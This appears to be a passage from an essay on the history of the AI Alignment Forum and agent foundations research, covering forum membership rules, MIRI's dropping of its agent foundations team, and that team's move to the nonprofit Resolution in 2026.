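The two also disagreed about what to compare the forum with. The administrator thought the forum was much easier to get into than a journal, because anybody could comment on LessWrong and expect a good comment to reach the forum within about a day. The student had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get into the forum, because a conference author at least knows how to submit and receives a decision. Posting on LessWrong and hoping somebody noticed felt passive to the student by comparison.

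The student was also uneasy about sending academics to a "rationality forum" to discuss AI safety. MIRI had built the old forum partly to avoid this embarrassment, and the new forum had brought it back. The administrator agreed that there was a risk to the field's reputation, but thought the readers LessWrong brought were worth it.

One possible remedy was a queue, in which outsiders would submit work for moderators to accept or refuse. The administrator objected that explaining every decision properly would take two or three full-time staff, and that authors would have to wait for a verdict before anyone could read their work. The administrator thought a trial membership would be worse, because people resent losing something more than never having had it. During the discussion, the administrator worked out a compromise. Each submission would appear on LessWrong immediately, and an administrator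 would decide within three working days whether to put it on the forum too, giving a one-sentence explanation for any refusal.

By August 2021 the forum had adopted almost exactly this. Authors now learned whether a moderator had turned their work down, which no one could tell from Likes on the old forum or promotions on the new one. The change made it easier to get a post onto the forum but not to become a member.

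### The rules in 2026

Those rules still stood in 2026. The forum's copy of its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, tells professional alignment researchers that even very good work may not be enough for membership. The administrators are likely to offer it only after several members are excited about someone's work. The copy still puts the membership at 50 to 100, as the developers did in 2018. That figure may not have been updated, since readers have complained that other parts of the page are out of date, including a reading list with nothing on interpretability.

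The forum didn't become the "single online hub" for the whole field that its founders had described. After the field had grown, one of the people who ran it wrote that they had never intended it as the central place for all alignment discussion. They had built it when nearly everyone in the field had read Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. They were now considering renaming it or shutting it down, but they seem to have done neither. No traffic total later than 2021 seems to be available, but organisations were still announcing themselves there in the summer of 2026.

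Agent foundations is still a visible part of what the two sites publish. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page lists many posts from 2026, including some on the old forum's topics. One from August examines the inner workings of a program that cooperates by finding proofs, and one from September begins a series on where to take logical induction next. The page also shows the kind of posts that members accept the Alignment Forum's rules to avoid. At least 15 of its posts from 2026 have a score of 1 and no comments, and one of those promotes AI agents for customer service.

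### After MIRI

By 2024 MIRI no longer employed an agent foundations team. It had turned mainly to arguing for a halt to the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or making it independent under MIRI's legal sponsorship, but decided to part with it. In August Demski published a post called "Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding".

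A LessWrong reader found it hard to understand why an organisation that wanted a halt would stop supporting research it thought necessary, since a halt is useful because it buys time for research. A MIRI staff member answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment work and might sponsor more, but that its leaders collectively didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it. The staff member still thought it good that the research existed.

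One supporter of the team at first thought the decision was a serious mistake and wrote an open letter against it, which he never published. After talking to the researchers, he concluded that they would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, but no such organisation existed yet. He helped set up a network called AFFINE to raise money for several of them, but it raised little. For a time, it seemed that each researcher would have to apply for funding separately.

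The wider field didn't depend on MIRI, though. LessWrong's list includes gatherings at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026, the proceedings of the ILIAD conference, and a fellowship run by a group called Dovetail. It also includes the July 2026 announcement of AIXI Labs, named after Hutter's ideal agent. Kosoy has published in machine learning conference proceedings, and between April and September 2026 she released three papers on predicting sequences. Researchers now use LessWrong partly to announce papers published and events held elsewhere, whereas posts on the old forum often contained the research itself.

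Some of MIRI's former researchers found a new employer in 2026. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute had joined with Timaeus, a small organisation working on alignment theory, to found a nonprofit called Sequent. It soon renamed itself Resolution. In its announcement on the AI Alignment Forum, Resolution argued that the experimental programmes at AI companies were unlikely to give anyone confidence in a superintelligent system before it was trained, so it would pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once, any of which might fail, and use AI to speed them up. It expected theory to help by giving researchers better ways to judge which directions to follow.

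Resolution has far more money than agent foundations researchers are used to. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into $108 million that is certain and $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that once expressed strong reservations about MIRI's research. The grant covers all of Resolution's work, so it doesn't show that the foundation has changed its mind about agent foundations.

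In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen named five members: himself, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant had all written on the old forum. The team is studying what concepts are, when one agent can trust another, and whether game theory could have better foundations. Gillen placed the team's work in a tradition that includes logical induction, UDT, reflective oracles and corrigibility, and recommended *Embedded Agency* to readers who wanted to know why it mattered.

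Gillen had reservations about joining, partly because an organisation that automates alignment research might also find ways to make AI more capable, which would leave less time to solve alignment. His best guess was that Resolution would avoid this, but he didn't want the team's arrival to count as an endorsement of everything else Resolution did. He also thought the team's research, like most work on AI safety, would probably be of little use if superintelligence came soon, and he agreed with MIRI that delaying superintelligence was generally more important.
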